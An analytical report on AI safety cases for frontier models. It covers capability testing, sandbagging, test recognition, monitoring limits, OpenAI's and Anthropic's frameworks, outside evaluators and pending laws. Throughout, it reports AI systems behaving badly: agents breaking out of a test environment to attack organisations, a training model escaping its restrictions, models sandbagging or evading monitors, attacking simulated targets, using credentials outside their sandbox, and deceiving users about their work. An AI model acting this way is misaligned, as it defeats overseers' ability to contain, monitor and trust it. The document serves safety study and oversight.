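A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, so testers have to try hard to make it succeed. They improve the prompts, give it tools and train it further on examples of people doing the task. Clymer and colleagues consider this extra training the best check available, since a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the ability. But the training can fail even when the model has the ability, because there may be too few examples, the model may be able to do the task only by a different method, or an advanced model may resist the training.

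Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep trying to improve the model's performance until no known technique would predictably improve it much further. Even then, a government with a private collection of unpublished software flaws could train the model on better examples than the testers have. They suggest setting the highest acceptable score low enough to allow for this.

A developer that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability has an incentive to test it less thoroughly. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks their model does badly. Spending another month improving prompts could also weaken the developer's case by revealing the ability.

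The testing errors to worry about are those that lower a model's score. An error that raises the score, such as when the model has already seen the answers in its training data, will only make the developer more cautious than necessary.

### When a model recognises the test

Scores can be too low because the model does not try. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had found by September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could sandbag undetected when testers told it to. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted.

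Models now often recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% when it reasoned at maximum length. Apollo had three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

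One response is to make the tests more like real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, and Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is a useful check, but it misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down.

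The possibility of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, limits how sure assessors can be that it lacks an ability, however many tests it fails. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the assessors think a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and one with it fails 5% of the time because the testers prompted it badly. If the model fails, the assessors can be 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%, sure that it lacks the ability. If there is also a 20% chance that a capable model would hide its ability, a capable model would fail 24% of the time, and the assessors could be only about 81% sure. Repeating the test would not take them above about 83%, because a model that is hiding its ability would fail every time.

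### Whether the proxy is easier than the harm

Failing a proxy task shows that a model cannot cause a harm only if causing the harm requires the ability the model lacked. A good proxy is either a step that every way of causing the harm requires or a clearly easier version of the harmful task. For example, exploiting a publicly known software flaw is usually easier than finding and exploiting an unknown one. A model that fails to exploit public flaws, even after a serious effort to help it, probably cannot find and exploit unknown ones.

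Many proxies are weaker than this. Clymer and colleagues describe testing whether a model could support itself on the internet by asking it to set up an account on a site for paid online tasks. A model that fails because it cannot operate the sign-up page might still earn money in another way. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its stealth tests might be too hard or too specific, in which case a model that failed them could still sabotage ordinary work. The reviewers added that failure on the awareness tests might reflect a lack of persistence or skill with tools.

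A model can fail a test that is harder than the dangerous task, or hard in a different way, and still be able to do the task. For a catastrophic hazard, the developer should therefore choose tests that are clearly easier than the task and accept that its model will sometimes pass them without being dangerous. As models improve, they will pass these easier tests first, so the developer will have to stop arguing that its model lacks the ability before the model actually has it.

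### Why inability claims expire

A model's abilities can grow after its release, because users find better prompts and build better tools, and some models go on learning. The developer is also working on a successor. The reviewers of the scheming case pointed out that situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other minds all make a product more useful. Unlike a nuclear operator, a developer whose safety case depends on the absence of these abilities is therefore working to make its own case false.

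The margin determines how long the claim can last. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a harmful project would take an expert 80 hours, and that in tests the model can complete work that would take an expert 10 hours. The margin looks like a factor of eight. But if the testers drew out only half of the model's ability, the real figure is 20 hours, and if users' tools double that, it becomes 40 hours. The margin is then a factor of two. If new models double the figure every four months, the claim covers successors for only four months. If the testers drew out only a quarter of the model's ability, the figure with users' tools is 80 hours, and even the current model has no margin.

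A developer can watch for improvements in tools and withdraw the model if the margin becomes too small, but only if it still controls the weights.

OpenAI's ratings of its models' cyberattack abilities show how quickly a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can lapse. Under the company's own policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

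| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|
| February | It releases the first model that it treats as "High" for cyberattacks, the level below |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra, then in development, is Critical |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The entry for 7 August comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The claim that no OpenAI model had reached the Critical level lapsed that day, more than three weeks before the company concluded it was false. OpenAI immediately tightened its security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. This is the right way to apply the burden of proof, because an inability argument fails as soon as the developer can no longer support it.

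OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

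### What has to replace inability

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra combines control with trustworthiness, relying on safeguards against misuse, the model's own behaviour and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

A control argument has the same form as an inability argument, but the claim is that the model and its users cannot do the harm while the restrictions are in place. It is harder to support because the restrictions have to keep working. Astra is safe only while its weights are secure and its filters hold against people trying to get past them, whereas a model without the ability would be safe even if somebody stole it or switched off the filters.

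Refusals alone cannot provide this. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would get through at least once 83% of the time. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the test requests were deliberately difficult and OpenAI also uses separate filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. But the safety case then depends on those other safeguards, and on whether a request that gets past one of them tends to get past the rest.

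Evidence that a model is trustworthy is harder still to gather, because it has to cover situations that testers did not think of. OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task in very hard cyber exercises. Sol attacked them in more than half of the runs and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then ran simulations in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. This time Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so nobody knows how often it would attack real ones.

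Even a large sample with no failures can leave room for many failures in wide use. In the 54,218 replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but neither received any at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a wider harmful plan. By the failure-free rule, this supports a rate of such actions below about 1 in 18,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. If the model performed a hypothetical million similar tasks a day, that limit would still allow about 55 such actions daily. The rule also assumes that the monitor would have caught every one.

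That assumption has become harder to defend. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. But much of the evidence of good behaviour comes from monitors of the same kind, so a weakness in them would undermine both the second layer and the evidence for the first.

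The same weakness affects any inability argument that OpenAI still makes about its models' other abilities. If a model can deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, a low score on, for example, a test for help with biological weapons is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier. OpenAI expects that if monitoring keeps deteriorating at this rate in future generations, it will soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Its models would presumably also be more capable by then, so OpenAI would have weaker evidence of control when it needed control more.

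## Safety cases for training and releasing frontier AI models

Most work on AI safety cases focuses on the point when a developer decides whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues think this is too late to start. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case at the design stage and revise it until the system is retired, so it records the decisions that made the system safe. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aerospace, where manufacturers test components against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. A test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe.

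The criticism is a little harsh on some of the research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. Clymer and colleagues thought their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues object that such remarks stayed brief. OpenAI learned from experience in 2026 why these points matter.

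### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of AI agents, working together, broke out of their test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring such tests properly. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could launch on time.

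A safety case for release would not have covered this, because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had the same gap. It required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and in July OpenAI had not yet judged that any of its models might be Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

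OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and is rewarded for success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company extended its monitoring to all training and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated classifiers flag signs of trouble for automated investigators. If an investigator reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

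The new 30-minute rule applied to a real incident on 20 September, when a research model in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If staff had followed the rule, the run would have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach. The monitors detected the breach but staff responded too slowly, so a safety case that relied on both detection and response would have been wrong about the response.

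OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This shortens the last step but not the time people take to decide to give the order, which probably accounted for most of the two and a half hours.

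### The guidelines of 28 September

During the pause, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure in the most detail:

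1. Before a run starts or continues, the training team documents its safeguards. These cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model works) keeps the model in, and how monitors would catch misbehaviour.
2. Someone other than the author writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
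3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan prepared in advance pauses every run that depends on it.
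6. After a serious incident, the company looks for the cause in the training process, tells any outsiders affected as soon as possible and publishes its findings.

Under the first step, developers use AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty training tasks, because a model that can win a reward by cheating will learn to cheat. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide it. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a rate at which this blocks further progress. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data for another model, so that they can undo its effects.

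The fifth step is the best part of the scheme. A rule like this is meant to prevent what happened at Boeing, which increased the power of its MCAS software without anyone reopening the safety case. The rule works only if the people who find a flaw know that a safety case depends on that flaw not existing.

The vetoes offer less protection than they seem to, because the reviewers read the same document, work for the same company and want the same model, so they may miss the same flaws. If each of three reviewers independently had a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 87.5%, but it would be lower if they tended to miss the same flaws. A company might also appoint someone unlikely to use their veto. OpenAI does propose to hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which would give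 them a personal reason to read it.

Automatic pauses apply only to alerts that nobody acknowledges, so a run continues if an engineer acknowledges an alert and then misjudges it or spends two hours investigating. False alarms make misjudgments more likely. For example, a monitor that checks 10 million sequences in a run and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 (invented figures) would raise 100 false alarms, and staff would soon learn to clear them quickly.

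The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining, internal use or public release, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full. He still doubted that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to record an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would give the company many more near misses to learn from, which it needs if the first successful attempt could be a disaster.

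### A model withheld

On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, it also emerged that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. This was not the model that had got online eight days earlier. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more than GPT-6 Astra had, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar".

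Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. This supports Feakins and colleagues' argument for starting early. Persistence and overstepping are closely related, so a developer who trains for one has reason to expect the other. A hazard analysis at the design stage could have listed overstepping as a hazard of training for persistence and set a limit on it before the run began, but OpenAI discovered the problem in a finished model.

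OpenAI did act on what it found, at some commercial cost, and it plans to train the same base model further. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best sign so far that OpenAI's reviews can affect whether a model is released, since a review that never stops a release gives no evidence of that. But the company has not published the score the model would have needed, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short.

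### Three stages

The scheme OpenAI described on 18 November fills some of the gaps in the guidelines. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for their work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the safeguards that matter most change from stage to stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the argument mainly rests on |
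|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Increasingly the model's own good behaviour, with controls on the system around it |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The same, with wider access |

During research, models have no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the gaps. The safety case for this stage is in effect a control argument, while the case for later stages rests mostly on the models' trustworthiness.

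The review for internal deployment has to rely on evidence collected while the model was in a sealed environment with nothing valuable in reach. Good behavior there is weak evidence of how the model will behave with an employee's files and an internet connection. Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection to proposals for a separate case at each stage of training, which they think would hide how decisions at one stage affect another. Separate reviews do no harm if a single case covers all of them and each review lists the assumptions that the next stage will break. OpenAI's description doesn't specify whether its reviews work this way, and it says only that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

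### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, organises its evidence around a periodic report on all its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3, of February 2026, replaced this firmer promise with published safety goals and Risk Reports. Earlier that month, Anthropic (2026) had noted that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

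The latest of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dates from August. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, comes closer to a safety case than anything OpenAI has published about training. It has eight main claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects everything a model does, is very unlikely.
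- The expected harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that appears only in certain contexts, is low.
- If known or context-dependent misalignment led towards a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
- If unknown, pervasive misalignment did so, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent it.
- Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
- The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

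The structure is good. It combines arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control, and its claim about threats is what engineers would call a completeness claim. Anthropic also lists defeaters, for example that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

Verbal estimates are harder to use. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that Anthropic has missed pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that its safeguards would contain it, the chance of missed misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the words mean 1% and 70%, also an ordinary reading, the chance is 0.3%, nearly seven times lower. Neither figure is the chance of a catastrophe, because the model would also have to attempt one and be capable of it. Multiplying also assumes that the two failures are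 unrelated. If Anthropic has missed the misalignment because its monitors are poor, the same monitors are less likely to stop the harm.

The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch errors, but it is a weak independent check on whether Claude models can be trusted.

Anthropic has since released newer models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the August report. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic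 acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that this would include offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

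METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a private version of the report and a great deal of internal data. These reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research.

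METR's staff reached this view after working at Anthropic from August to October. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of their main report, METR could publish its conclusions on risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. A regulator's inspectors also see secrets they cannot publish, but unlike METR they can shut down a plant.

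OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of its alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

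- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Most of the argument depends on the last claim, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if the tests and monitors would probably have missed it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the assessors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is subversive. If the tests and monitors would expose a subversive model 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 1%. If they would expose it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than its predecessor's did, so Apollo would do well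 to settle this claim before interpreting the other results.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's task extremely narrow. METR had asked to examine internal incidents, but OpenAI did not agree to this for the initial assessment. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four teams will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main reason to have such teams on site.

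### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require the largest developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks, and companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both requirements. In it, OpenAI promises to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and to include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If OpenAI follows this rule, every model will have a list of conditions that trigger a revision of its justification. The framework also treats the abilities a model shows in testing as a minimum, since users may later draw out more.

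The framework's limits come mostly from the laws. Its risk tiers describe what a model can do, and none sets a maximum probability of disaster. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers those used inside the company only in some cases. The July incident happened during testing, which is part of the stage the framework covers least.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

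| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and the power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is closest to the traditional safety case because a developer would have to persuade somebody else before going ahead. But approval at release would not have stopped the July attack. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could see training and testing, although most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

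Companies have influenced these efforts. Calvin criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and he pointed out that the company had dropped its own commitment to pause. Amodei replied by citing Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its decision to delay its Mythos model, both of which he presented as costly, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He has since argued for a federal minimum standard and against broad limits on what states can do, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

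### How the cases measure up

A safety case for a catastrophic hazard should state how much risk is acceptable and how confident its authors are. Somebody independent should be able to challenge it, and new evidence should reliably lead to its revision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Levels of ability that require safeguards | Levels of ability, and verdicts such as "low" |
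| Confidence | A second risk estimate in each dissent, written for internal reviewers | Likelihoods in words, claim by claim |
| Independent challenge | Internal dissent, and four outside teams with narrow tasks | METR, with wide access but many redactions |
| Trigger for revision | Automatic pauses and a plan for invalidated cases, both new | Updates between reports, and early warning thresholds |

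Both companies are weakest at specifying the limit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological weapons, but says nobody knows what test result would have meant that it had. Unless outsiders know that result in advance, they can't tell whether a company decided carefully or moved the threshold as the model approached it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November that society should limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and require safeguards before each successive limit. That would be clearer, but it would limit ability without stating an acceptable probability of disaster.

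Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows what happens when confidence is vague as well. In April it defined the threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress in AI abilities, and it has since revised the definition. METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. If the two measures are comparable, the April threshold falls within that range. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic cannot be confident that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, but he thinks the two models are reasonably close in ability. Under the burden of proof that OpenAI applied to Astra in August, Anthropic would have had to act as if the threshold had been crossed.

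Independent challenge depends on employees being willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following procedure. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the researchers say they acted within their duties, and that a research manager says OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make employees more reluctant to help assessors. The three researchers also regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

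OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can overrule the company's managers. According to testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's non-profit mission, the committee has twice formally requested a delay to models. But the committee is part of OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but objects that a private company should not make that decision. The objection is sound, because a company that can withhold a model on its own authority can also release one.

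David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, resigned in the autumn over how the company learns from failure. He argues that releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

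Both are right, but about different events. OpenAI's August and September pauses followed break-outs, so it learned then in the way Robinson describes. But it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before any user had the model. Anthropic's most recent delay did not follow an incident either. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei calls the waiting period experimental. It could give Anthropic's reviewers time to find a reason to stop, if the company has decided beforehand what would count as one.
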